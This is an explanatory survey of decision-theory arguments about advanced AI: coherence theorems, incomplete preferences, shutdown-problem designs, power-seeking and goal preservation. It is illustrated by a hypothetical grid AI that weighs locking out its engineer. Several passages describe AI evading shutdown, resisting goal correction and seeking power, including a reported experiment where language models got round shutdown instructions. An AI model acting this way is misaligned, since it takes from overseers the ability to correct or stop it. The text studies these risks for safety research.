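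A more promising objection concerns how an AI learns. According to Dung, Railton suggests that learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation might be closely linked to learning to respond to evidence in general. Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as support. If he is right, developers might find it hard to produce a very capable AI that lacks moral abilities. Dung replies that abilities aren't motives, so to undermine the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that an agent needs particular goals to have or learn certain abilities.

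Dung thinks reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward, gives some evidence against this. Developers can train systems to pursue almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing the game as intended. But Dung leaves open whether the same would hold for a system that had to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems.

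Michele Campolo, who proposed the free agents design, makes the bolder claim that for any conscious agent, there is some knowledge that would make it act morally. The argument is about agents that can feel good or bad. If pressing a button would spare you from terrible suffering later, you would press it. Campolo expects that most people would also press it to spare a stranger, even if they would feel no guilt or pity whatever they did. They know what suffering is like and that the stranger can suffer too, and Campolo thinks this knowledge guides both decisions.

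The example suggests that people can act on another's suffering without feeling anything at the time. But most people who consider it already care about strangers, and they would still care without the guilt and pity. An agent that cared only about its own suffering could know exactly what the stranger's would be like and still not press the button. Here too, the argument has to get from "this matters to me" to "this matters to me when it happens to you", and it isn't obvious that more knowledge would help.

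Campolo also argues that an agent who doubts that anything matters should still act morally. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that nothing matters, but gives a 1% chance to a moral view on which pressing the button to spare the stranger is worth 100. Pressing it is then worth 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. The moral view settles the choice because both options are worth 0 if nothing matters. This argument applies to an AI that wants to do whatever really matters. But an AI that wants only to maximise hours of supply would score both options by those hours, whatever its doubts about morality.

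Campolo, unlike Gewirth and Korsgaard, proposes an empirical test. If someone built an AI without moral instructions and it began to act morally as it learned more, that would support the claim, and repeated failures would count against it. Today's language models are poor subjects because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it guidance on how to behave, and developers then train many of them to behave well.

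## The case that a capable AI need not have one complete ordering

The grid AI could compare any two outcomes of the storm, given their utilities of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0. A different AI might want the hospital to be safe and the engineer to stay in charge, but have no rate for trading one against the other. The coherence arguments suggest that such an AI would waste things it wants, so it, its developers or its competitors would eventually settle the trade-off. Critics reply that it could leave the trade-off unsettled permanently and lose nothing.

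### What the theorems assume

Writers on AI often cite theorems for the claim that an agent must either act as an expected-utility maximiser or risk choosing a dominated strategy. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found that none establishes this.

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Jeffrey take completeness as an axiom and don't involve avoidable losses. Proofs that inconsistent probabilities lead to guaranteed losses, like the contract that lost the grid AI 0.2 units whatever the residents decided, constrain only an agent's beliefs. Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky relies on, does concern dominated strategies. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent with gaps in its preferences would lose anything.

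Thornley finds a similar weakness in Omohundro's argument from cyclic preferences. An AI that prefers supplier A to supplier B and has no view on how supplier C compares lacks a full ranking, but it has no cycle for a broker to exploit.

One commenter complained that Thornley's definition of "coherence theorem" was too narrow. Yudkowsky's looser definition covers any theorem that links avoiding some kind of self-inflicted loss to some kind of consistency, and the commenter would have included von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Thornley replied that people may use the term as they like, but that on any definition either no such theorems exist or they don't support the conclusion about AI. That seems right, but money-pump arguments, which aren't theorems, might still show that a competent agent needs complete preferences.

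### A money pump that the AI can refuse

Suppose the grid AI can pay for one project this year. Let A be a second power line to the hospital, A+ the same line with 1 unit of money left over, and B a new control room from which the engineers can always overrule the AI. The AI prefers A+ to A, but it has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B.

An AI that prefers neither A+ nor B may be indifferent between them, or it may have a gap in its preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a book that defends the axioms, uses small losses to tell the two apart. If the AI were indifferent, taking away the spare unit that makes A+ better than A would make it prefer B. If it has a gap, losing the unit may leave it still without a preference. No utility function can represent a gap that remains after the loss, because B would need the same utility as both A+ and A, while A+ needs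 a higher utility than A.

An AI with a similar gap between obeying the engineer and making the hospital safer could do either in the storm, and nobody could work out which from its preferences and beliefs. But it wouldn't be choosing its own standards in Totschnig's sense, because it would have no reason to choose one action over the other.

Now the AI holds A+, and a contractor offers to swap it for B. The AI accepts, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. The contractor then offers A for B, and the AI accepts again. It has its hospital line back but has lost the spare unit, even though it knew about both offers in advance.

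The AI with cyclic preferences wanted every swap it made, but the AI with gaps in its preferences could have refused either of its two swaps. If it tosses a fair coin whenever it faces a gap, it loses the unit only a quarter of the time. Gustafsson admits that this is a poor scheme for an exploiter, because the AI might stop after the first swap, and the contractor would then have only exchanged one project for another.

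Thornley proposes a rule that removes even this risk. Under the rule, the AI never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+, it may keep B but may not take A. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it loses nothing by following the rule.

The rule never makes the AI act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own responses. Suppose the rule forbids option X because the AI turned down a better option W, and the AI prefers X to everything else still available. By transitivity, it also prefers W to all of those options. An AI that foresaw this would have taken W.

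Gustafsson nevertheless thinks that rationality rules out gaps. He holds that a series of choices can't be irrational unless one of the choices was, or the agent's beliefs or preferences were. Ending up with A was a mistake, but accepting B didn't seem to be one, since the AI could have stopped there. Swapping B for A didn't seem to be one either, since A+ was no longer available and the AI didn't consider A worse than B. If neither swap was irrational, the fault must lie in the AI's preferences.

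This may be a good argument about rationality, but it is weaker evidence of what an AI will do. A developer could program Thornley's rule, or training could produce it, even if no one can say what would be wrong with accepting A when it is offered. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so those arguments don't apply to an AI with incomplete preferences either.

### A theorem about agents with gaps

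Sami Petersen (not the Petersen who made the argument about superethical AI) made the rule precise in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). At each step, the agent rules out any plan that it likes less than another plan still open to it. It may pick any of the rest, except one that it likes less than a plan it could have chosen earlier. Petersen proved that an agent following this procedure never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

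The proof covers decisions with a finite number of possible plans, and it assumes that the agent has precise probabilities and stable preferences. Those preferences needn't be transitive, but they can't contain a cycle with even one strict preference. For an agent that picks a favourite plan afresh at each step, the proof also assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent would do after it. This condition would fail if the engineer handed over a control only when she expected the AI not to misuse it. The proof doesn't need the condition for an agent that predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them.

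Philosophers still disagree about how an agent with gaps in its preferences should choose between gambles. Suppose a clerk tosses a coin to decide which of two sealed envelopes contains the order for the hospital line and which the order for the control room, then adds 1 unit of money to the first envelope. The AI has no preference between the contents of the two envelopes, whichever way the coin fell. Yet the first envelope gives it an equal chance of either project with a spare unit, and the second gives it the same chances without the spare unit. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that a rational agent must prefer the first. If they are right, an AI could have no preference between two outcomes and still have firm preferences between many gambles that involve them.

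### Whether the gaps would last

Even if gaps do no harm, an AI might gain by closing them. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue this in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which retracts a view that Wentworth had published four years earlier. They model an agent with gaps as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In their example, John and David share a pizza and have these utilities for three of the toppings:

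| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Suppose that on 30 evenings in the coming year John and David will have a mushroom pizza they can swap for anchovy, and on 60 others they will have an anchovy pizza they can swap for pepperoni. John vetoes every swap to anchovy and David vetoes every swap to pepperoni, so they keep the pizzas they have, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

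They can do better with a contract. John gives up his veto, and David tosses a coin to decide whether to give up his. On average, 30 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 30 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, so the net effect is to turn 30 mushroom pizzas into pepperoni. John and David each gain 30 units of utility. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like these has a reason to bind or rewrite itself to close them.

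They present this as an informal argument and acknowledge its weak points. The argument assumes that John and David consider only the present swap when they trade but the whole year when they sign the contract, and that both expect the same offers.

The argument also assumes that an agent will refuse every swap across a gap. The committee does, which is why it misses gains, but Petersen's agent may cross a gap in either direction. If that agent had a mushroom pizza and knew it could swap it for anchovy and then for pepperoni, it could accept both offers without a contract.

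Commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that this agent fills the gaps in its preferences anyway, because it picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had a complete ordering that favoured that plan. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. If the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will reach the hay, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay to water. Given the same choice again, it might go to the water.

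Petersen seems right about the mule's preferences, but the engineer is affected by what the AI does after it has chosen. If the AI has committed to the hospital line, the fact that it could just as easily have chosen her control room will not help her much.

Surprises can narrow the AI's choices further. Suppose it gave up A+ for B, expecting no more offers, and the contractor then offers it A. The rule forbids A, so the AI keeps B, exactly as it would if it preferred B. Petersen accepts that the rule fills in part of the ordering here, but proves that there is a limit to this in cases without chance events. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the AI can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. However many surprises it meets, it can still choose freely between at least as many options as there are groups. In this example, it can still choose either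 the best hospital project or the best control room, and only inferior versions are ruled out.

A more serious reason to expect complete preferences is that they are simpler. For any capable AI with gaps in its preferences, somebody could probably build one about as capable without gaps, and it wouldn't need to remember which options it had turned down. Training might well produce the simpler design, even though an AI doesn't need complete preferences to avoid losses.

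### What competence requires

An AI with complete preferences could also depart from expected-utility maximisation. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) considers whether violating each axiom exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss, and reports that nobody has produced an argument that violating continuity does.

The closest anyone has come involves agents like the grid AI, which won't accept any risk of overriding the residents, however small. It will pay 1 unit to remove a 10% risk and the same to remove a 0.01% risk. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation, because the price stays fixed while the benefit shrinks towards nothing. But the AI gets a real reduction in risk each time, so it never pays for nothing, and Bales doubts that capable AIs would necessarily avoid such deals. Avoiding guaranteed losses is therefore a weaker condition than maximising expected utility.

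On completeness, Bales is closer to the defenders of the classical view. He treats preferences as dispositions to choose because he wants to model what an AI does, and he suspects that the money-pump argument against gaps succeeds for this purpose. But a gap can also show up in behaviour. An AI might choose B over A+ on some days and A over B on others, and it would lose nothing as long as it never did both in one series of swaps.

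### How developers build AI

The discussion so far concerns what preferences a capable AI could have. Some critics also doubt that developers will actually build an advanced AI with one fixed goal.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), questions the common picture of an advanced AI as a set of abilities controlled by an outer loop that pursues one fixed goal. An AI could instead be like nostalgebraist, unsure about morality and open to persuasion. One commenter agreed that training on complicated rewards would produce something like moral uncertainty by default, and expected an AI's goals to vary with the situation and shift with experience. The commenter was less confident that people could change the mind of an AI much smarter than they are.

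*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* gives a reason to expect a single goal anyway. If training scores an AI on one measure, any other goal will sometimes distract the AI and lower its score. Training will then weaken that goal, and the more the goal distracts, the faster it will weaken. Eventually the AI would pursue the measure at the expense of everything else.

This seems plausible for an AI that trains long enough on one measure in every kind of situation. But when two plans earn the same score, training doesn't favor either, so a gap in the AI's ordering could remain there. The AI may also end up with a different goal from the one its developers score. Levine notes that systems trained by reward often don't adopt the reward as their goal, particularly in situations unlike those in training.

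Developers would also find it very hard to write down a fixed goal in advance. For example, if the evaluator for an AI meant to maximise the number of paper clips counts the clips the AI can see, the AI gains nothing from clips behind its back and may spend its time staring at a pile of them. If it instead counts clips in the AI's internal picture of the world, the count may fail as soon as the AI learns to represent the world differently. Developers are therefore likely to train the evaluator on examples, and it may keep changing as the AI learns.

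A trained evaluator makes mistakes, and a planner that searches through thousands of plans will tend to find the ones the evaluator overrates. An evaluator that has learned from ordinary storms might give a high score to blacking out the whole region because none of its examples resembled that. Such errors are a good reason to doubt that an AI's ordering would stay fixed or match what its developers wanted. But the evaluator still gives every plan a number, and an AI that follows the numbers can compare any two plans, so the errors are no reason to expect gaps in the ordering.

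Limits on computation don't rule out a complete ordering either. If outcomes differ in 20 yes-or-no respects, there are about a million outcomes and 550 billion pairs, far too many to consider one at a time, but a formula that adds up 20 weights ranks them all. Finding weights that still seem right in particular cases takes work, and an AI that compared outcomes only when it needed to might never compare most of the pairs.

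Some neuroscientists describe agents as predictors instead of utility maximisers. In the version that Levine sets out, an agent's goal is a probability distribution over what it would like to observe. For example, an animal with a goal that makes a normal body temperature almost certain would be surprised by a chill and would look for warmth. Such an agent gives each policy the score

expected surprise relative to the goal − information it expects to gain

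and picks a policy with a low score. The surprise of an observation is −log g, where g is its probability under the goal. If the grid AI's goal gives "lights on" a probability of 0.9 and "lights off" a probability of 0.1, their surprises are about 0.11 and 2.30. Minimising expected surprise is then the same as maximising expected utility, with utilities of −0.11 and −2.30.

The second term is the main departure from the classical theory, because it makes the agent value information directly. An expected-utility maximiser values information only for what it can do with it. But every policy still gets a single score, so the agent has a complete ordering of its policies.

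A more practical way to avoid one ordering of everything is to limit the options an AI chooses between. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) gives the example of a chess program that considers only legal moves, and so will never hack its way out of a game. A grid AI built the same way would not consider locking the engineer out, so it would not need to rank that option.

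According to the post, many developers will probably prefer limited AIs, if only because they don't want a malfunctioning one to destroy their data. The post's example is a trading AI that copies what a profit maximiser would do, except where that would be illegal. Very roughly, this might double the cost of training, since developers would have to train both the maximiser and its imitator. Judging whether a trade was legal would also take longer than measuring a day's profit. The preference for limited AIs might weaken as AI becomes more capable and people want to give it broader tasks.

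### Using gaps and priorities to make AI accept shutdown

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* urged Thornley to describe a capable and useful AI that had incomplete preferences but didn't seem foolish. Thornley was already working on one to solve the shutdown problem, which is the problem of designing an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise does its job well.

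*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment in which several language models, including GPT-5, sometimes got round a shutdown instruction to finish their tasks.

They also summarise a proof by Thornley that explains the difficulty. An AI that prefers the button unpressed will try to stop people pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get someone to press it. An AI discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one or the other. An AI that was exactly indifferent would avoid both problems, but the slightest improvement to either outcome would give it a preference.

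A preference gap differs from indifference in that a small improvement to one option doesn't make the AI prefer it. Suppose the engineer may switch the grid AI off at midnight or leave it running until morning. For any given shutdown time, the AI prefers more resources to fewer, but it has no preference between outcomes with different shutdown times. Jamming the switch would use 1 unit of resources, leaving the AI 1 unit worse off whichever time it shut down. Since the AI also sees no advantage in making the later time more likely, it leaves the switch alone.

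Wentworth's objection to Petersen's agent matters most here. An AI that settled the gaps in its preferences at the start might happen to choose a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then prevent the engineer from changing that. Petersen replied that Thornley's full proposal includes further requirements to prevent this, but had not yet worked out formally how they would combine with the rule for avoiding losses.

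Benavoli and colleagues give up continuity instead. Suppose an AI adds the value of obeying a shutdown instruction to the value of its task. If obedience is worth 1,000, the AI will evade shutdown to finish a job worth 1,001. Giving obedience a higher value only raises how much a task must be worth to outweigh it. They therefore rank obedience above any task, so the AI considers the task only when its options are equally obedient. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because a dictionary orders words by their second letters only when the first letters match. An AI with these preferences can still compare any two options.

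Absolute priority is as awkward to apply here as an absolute ban on overriding the residents. Almost anything the grid AI does could slightly change the chance that a shutdown command fails to reach it, so the AI would hardly ever consider the power supply.

Benavoli and colleagues also want AI to allow for gaps in people's preferences. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, without letting people say they can't compare the two. Someone who has to choose anyway may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, and so look irrational to the AI. An AI that is confident about what a person wants, and thinks she chooses irrationally, has less reason to let her overrule it. If the engineer can't decide between the hospital line and the control room, the AI shouldn't take her changing answers as evidence that it knows better.

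## Whether having a utility function makes an AI's conduct predictable

Suppose the grid AI has no gaps in its preferences, satisfies every axiom and maximises expected utility without error. The engineer still can't tell what it will do in a storm unless she knows something about its utility function. How much she needs to know varies with what the function is allowed to depend on. If it may depend on anything, knowing that the AI has a utility function doesn't help her predict what it will do.

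### A utility function for a twitching robot

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) shows how to construct a utility function that fits any given system's behaviour. For every possible history of events, the function assigns 1 to the action the system would take next and 0 to any other action. The system then scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score, so it maximises the function. For a single run, it is enough to assign 1 to the history the system in fact produces and 0 to all others.

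This method of constructing a utility function works for a robot that only twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a list of random actions. None of them seems to want anything, and it is hard to see what exploiting a twitching robot would mean.

This is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern. Most of their axioms concern gambles, and in a world without chance the axioms require little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes. If the outcomes are entire histories, a ranking can put the actual history first and still be transitive. Omohundro's driver, who wastes fuel going round in circles, could rank days spent driving in circles above other days. Philosophers have the same difficulty when they defend an axiom against a counterexample by describing the outcomes in more detail. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and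 Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, credits John Broome with the warning that this defence can leave the axioms with no content.

Shah disputes the argument that an intelligent AI will look like an expected-utility maximiser, and that a slightly wrong utility function would therefore be catastrophic. Many utility functions don't carry that risk. Suppose a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest. If someone mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah stubs a toe, the worst that mistake can cause is a stubbed toe. The argument only works if the AI has goals, and Shah says intelligence alone doesn't imply goals. A system could predict the world extremely well and still do nothing but twitch if its predictions weren't connected to its actions.

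He agrees that nobody would build such a thing. He argues that the reason to expect goals then comes from what people build, which the theorems don't cover.

### Ruling out the trivial functions

One reply is to restrict what utilities may depend on. If the AI cares only about the state of the grid at midnight, it can't care about having twitched on the way there. Shah accepts that the theorem is more interesting when outcomes are snapshots of the world, but he sees no reason to assume an AI's utilities would depend only on snapshots. He also says snapshots can't capture everything we care about. For example, a village can be in exactly the same state at midnight whether or not the AI asked for the residents' consent. The restriction makes an AI easier to predict, but it leaves out much of what people want an AI to respect.

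Another reply is to prefer simple utility functions. Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, points out that nobody can use Shah's function to predict the robot, because writing the function down requires knowing what the robot will do. A program that prints "twitch" over and over is much shorter than one that models the world and looks for the twitches with the highest utility, and predicts the robot just as well. But a chess program's moves are usually easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by tracing its code by hand. Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to treat it as an expected-utility maximiser.

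Shah answered that this is partly a fact about the person making the prediction. Some of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want things, but they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. Fernandez also has a version that doesn't depend on who is predicting, which uses the length of the shortest program that predicts the system. But another commenter noted that applying such a test to a proposed AI requires working out how the AI would behave and comparing that with what various maximisers would do. Anyone who can do that could ask directly whether the AI would deceive people.

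Shah does think simplicity matters when a program stores its utility function explicitly. Such a function has to be fairly short, and he expects that an AI maximising it would usually pursue goals.

Another reply is that the engineer could test the AI in other situations, such as a thousand simulated storms. A function that assigns 1 to last Tuesday's history and 0 to everything else gives the AI no reason to prefer any action in those storms, so it can't explain a pattern across them. But Shah's longer recipe has an entry for every possible history, so it fits the simulations too. Suppose the AI locks the engineer out in one simulation to save the hospital, and in another, with the same forecasts, lets the hospital lose power to leave her in charge. These choices are inconsistent only if the two simulations offered the same outcomes. Testing the AI in many situations therefore helps only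 if we also limit what counts as a different outcome.

### What caring only about the end rules out

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2024) uses such a combination. In its setting, the world is in one state at each time step, and the agent's action determines the next state with certainty. The agent's policy may depend on the time and the current state. The agent values only the state at some final time.

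Suppose the grid AI has one repair crew and three depots, in the north, at the hospital and in the south. Its utility depends only on where the crew is when a storm arrives at midnight, and the crew can drive between any two depots in an hour. One policy is to leave the crew wherever it is. If that policy is optimal, the north must be at least as good as the other two depots, because the AI could move the crew from there and doesn't. The same reasoning applies to the hospital and the south, so all three depots must be equally good, which makes every other policy optimal too.

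The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state one step before the end is the value of the best final state the agent can reach from it, and so on back to the start. A policy is optimal if it always moves to a state with the highest value available. If the policy sometimes picks A over B and sometimes B over A, when it could have had either, then A and B must have equal value, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if a chain of these equalities links every final state, only a function that values them all equally fits the policy. Otherwise, a function that values some final states more than others also fits. Suppose the AI sometimes leaves the crew alone in the north or at the hospital, but always moves it from the south to the hospital. This policy is optimal if the north and the hospital are equally good and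 the south is worse.

The proof doesn't use a broker or money pump, which is an advantage over the older arguments. The result also extends to agents that are only nearly optimal, for which an inconsistency means that two final states are close in value rather than exactly equal.

But the theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the final state. If the depots are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the AI and each drive uses fuel worth 5 to it, the best policy is always to leave the crew where it is. Wentworth and Lorell say that if rewards along the way can be assigned freely, any policy is optimal for some set of rewards. They conclude that consistency does rule out some policies when long-range aims dominate an agent's choices. The theorem also assumes that the AI always knows which state it is in, and they say the proof fails completely without that assumption.

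A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asked why anyone should expect a superintelligence to have a utility function of this restricted kind. The best answer probably comes from how developers train AI. If a company scores its AI on whether the hospital still had power at midnight, the AI has little reason to value driving in circles for its own sake. That is a good argument, but it depends on how developers score the AI. It also doesn't establish what the AI's goal will be, because an AI that always sends the crew to the hospital is no more consistent than one that always sends it as far from the hospital as possible.

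### Predicting an AI with unknown desires

Bostrom argued that some means are useful for a very wide range of goals. These means include survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. If he is right, an engineer could predict some of the AI's conduct without knowing its goals.

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) distinguishes between what would help an AI and what it would be rational for the AI to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many things, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take a long time and he might fail. Likewise, an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop new technology first.

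Gallow works out what an AI would probably pursue by imagining that its desires are chosen at random. A desire function assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, including what the AI itself does. Before the draw, the expected number is the same for every world. Each number is equally likely to be above or below that expected value by any given amount, and is independent of the others.

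If an AI with random desires compares two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, however complicated the decision. With more options, the chances can differ. Gallow proved that in a one-off choice between n options, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen. None can have more than a 50% chance, because the AI would have to prefer it to every other option, and it is only 50% likely to prefer it to any one of them. If we treat the storm as a single choice between phoning the engineer, obeying her, ignoring her and locking her out, then someone with no idea what the AI wants should put the chance of a lockout between 12.5% and 50%. The details of the storm can move the figure only within that range.

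Gallow found three biases.

The AI is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. (This result also assumes that the random numbers follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same spread for every world.) An option with many possible results averages over many random numbers, so its expected utility usually ends up near the middle. An option with one certain result is more often the best available, and also more often the worst. The spread of an option's expected utility is proportional to

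√(p₁² + p₂² + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of its possible results. That gives 1 for a certain result and about 0.71 for a coin toss. If the AI chooses between one certain result and two coin tosses, all leading to different worlds, it takes the certain result about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32% of the time. The bias is real but small. It may even work against part of Bostrom's list, since an AI that improves its own thinking can't be sure what it will choose afterwards.

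The second bias is towards keeping its desires. Suppose the AI can keep them and later choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that would make it choose a. By its present standards, keeping its desires gets it whichever of the two it likes better, while changing them gets it only a. So the AI compares one random number with the larger of two others. If all three come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three. Gallow doesn't claim that this holds in every decision, but he expects the same mechanism to operate in many. (Whether a real AI would keep its goals depends on much else.)

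Its third bias, towards choices that leave it more choices later, can be very strong. For example, an AI might be offered a different prize each day in a game that ends when it takes one. If it foresees its own later choices, it takes the first prize only if it likes that prize best of all. When the prizes' values to the AI are drawn from the same distribution, it passes up the first prize 80% of the time with five prizes and 99% of the time with 100.

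An option that leaves an AI more choices can still be less safe. In another of Gallow's examples, an AI can take an option that guarantees its survival and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. An AI that picks a complete plan at random is much more likely to start by playing roulette, because only one plan starts with the safe option.

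Gallow thinks these biases at best weakly support the view that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity. Getting rid of people might leave a lot to chance, because the result would depend heavily on how they responded. It might also leave the AI with fewer choices, since other agents tend to create decisions for it to make. And an outcome can be more likely than the alternatives but still unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

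These probabilities measure an observer's ignorance, and no developer picks an AI's desires at random. Someone who knew that the grid AI's training had rewarded uninterrupted supply could give a much more accurate probability, which might be above or below Gallow's range.

### How far power predicts conduct

Gallow finds no general bias towards power in the ordinary sense. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sees more truth in the claim about power than Gallow does, and tries to state it precisely. He defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries over final outcomes that it could bring about by its actions. Like Gallow, he considers an expected-utility maximiser with random utilities, but he assumes less about how they are drawn. He assumes that the draw treats all outcomes alike, excludes no utility function in advance, and almost never produces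 an agent that is indifferent to everything.

When the agent must choose between two positions, it is more likely than not to choose one that offers every lottery the other offers, plus more. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose that position, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Extra money or computing power might come close to extending the range this way. Survival usually widens the range too, because a destroyed agent can only do nothing, and a surviving agent has that option along with others.

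Real choices rarely fit this description, since gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney therefore also compares ranges by size and shape, ignoring which outcomes they involve. An agent is at least as likely to choose the first of two positions as the second if swapping some outcomes would make the first's range include the second's. It is strictly more likely to choose the first if the second's range would then lie inside the first's without touching its boundary.

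This still leaves many positions that nobody can rank. Tarsney proved that no measure of power could rank every pair of positions and always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares the power to rule out any one outcome with the power to make any one outcome more likely. The table below gives the best expected utility that each of two agents can get when there are four outcomes. The first agent thinks one outcome is terrible and the rest are fine, and the second thinks one is wonderful and the rest are worthless.

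| The agent's power | One outcome worth 0, three worth 1 | One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome, leaving the others at 1/3 each | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An agent that finds only one outcome bad wants protection from it, while an agent that finds only one outcome good wants a better chance of reaching it. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent a random draw tends to produce can't predict which of these powers the agent will probably seek.

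Shah's problem also arises in Tarsney's simplest comparisons. If the grid AI locks the engineer out, it can still do everything she would have ordered, so the lockout seems to give it every outcome it could reach before and more. But it can no longer bring about a night on which she stayed in charge. If the AI's utilities may depend on whether she stayed in charge, neither position offers every outcome the other does, and the lockout isn't simply an increase in power. Tarsney grants that an AI might dislike seeking power for its own sake, so no prediction would be certain. He adds that an observer who knows nothing about the AI has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it.

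The prediction is more useful for an AI that could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would rank any other position above fully absolute power, and most would accept large sacrifices or risks to get it if the alternative left them with little influence. The theory predicts little in a world where even the strongest agents are far from absolute power and seeking power is dangerous. Tarsney doesn't estimate how likely an AI would be to seek power when it had a poor chance of success and much to lose by failing, which is what the engineer would most want to know.

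An AI's pursuit of power doesn't always reduce anyone else's. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. By his definition, each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict begins when agents want different things and won't give way.

### What a forecast about people would need

A utility function makes the form of an AI's conduct predictable. An engineer who knows which differences the AI cares about can predict that it won't pay three fees to switch suppliers and end up with the one it started with. She can also predict that it will look at free evidence before acting. These predictions hold whether the AI wants to protect her authority or abolish it.

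An AI might also be able to predict itself when nobody else can. It has access to its own weights and forecasts, and an agent that plans several steps ahead has to anticipate its later choices. In Gallow's example, an AI wants only paper clips. Researchers, whose predictions are always correct, have analysed its program and predicted whether it will hand over one clip tomorrow. If they predicted that it would, they have already given it 100. Today the AI may give up 90 clips to avoid learning their prediction.

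If the AI knew the prediction, it would gain nothing by handing over a clip, so it would refuse. The researchers would have foreseen this and given it nothing. If it didn't know, handing over the clip would be strong evidence that it had received the 100 clips, and Gallow's AI acts on such evidence. An AI that foresees this gives up 90 clips to stay ignorant, hands over one more and ends up with 9. An AI that makes a plan at the start and sticks to it gives up nothing today, hands over one clip tomorrow and ends up with 99. The two AIs have the same goal and the same information, so a utility function doesn't fully determine an AI's policy. We also need to know how the AI treats its own future choices.

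To predict how an AI will treat them, people need to know its goal, its beliefs and its abilities. They may not be able to learn these from its behaviour alone. In the consent example, years of observation showed only that d was between 0.25 and 0.875.

Forecasters sometimes need to know the AI's goal precisely and sometimes only roughly. In the storm, phoning the engineer has an expected utility of 0.8 + 0.15q, where q is the AI's estimate of the chance that she will change her mind, so the total lies between 0.8 and 0.95. If the AI assigns a lockout a utility below 0.8, it won't lock her out, whatever q is. If it assigns a lockout more than 0.95, it will lock her out even when it is sure she would change her mind. Between those figures its choice depends on q, and a small error in estimating either q or the lockout's utility can reverse the forecast.

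All these figures are based on the AI putting the risk to the transformer at one in five. If it thought the transformer was more likely to burn out, it might lock the engineer out even if it gave a lockout a utility below 0.8. An AI that rated a lockout as badly as a burnt-out transformer would have no reason to lock her out, whatever it believed about the storm. If the engineer disconnected the remote lock and the AI had no other way to keep her out, she wouldn't need to know how it rated a lockout.

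## Whether an AI that understands its goals would keep them

All these forecasts assume that the AI will keep the same utility function. Bostrom argued that it usually would, because an AI judges any change to its final goals by the goals it has at the time. If he is right, an AI that understood its own goals would be good at protecting them, even from an engineer who wanted to correct a mistake in them.

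### Judging a new goal by the old one

Take an AI that values only the number of trees planted. It will plant 10 today whatever happens, and it expects to plant 90 more over the coming year. Tonight it could switch to valuing only park benches, and then it would never plant another tree. Keeping its goal therefore yields 100 expected trees, and switching yields 10. The AI still values trees when it makes the choice, so it refuses to switch. The 500 benches it would have built count for nothing, however highly its future self would have rated them. (The bias towards keeping desires that Gallow found among randomly chosen ones comes from the same kind of comparison.)

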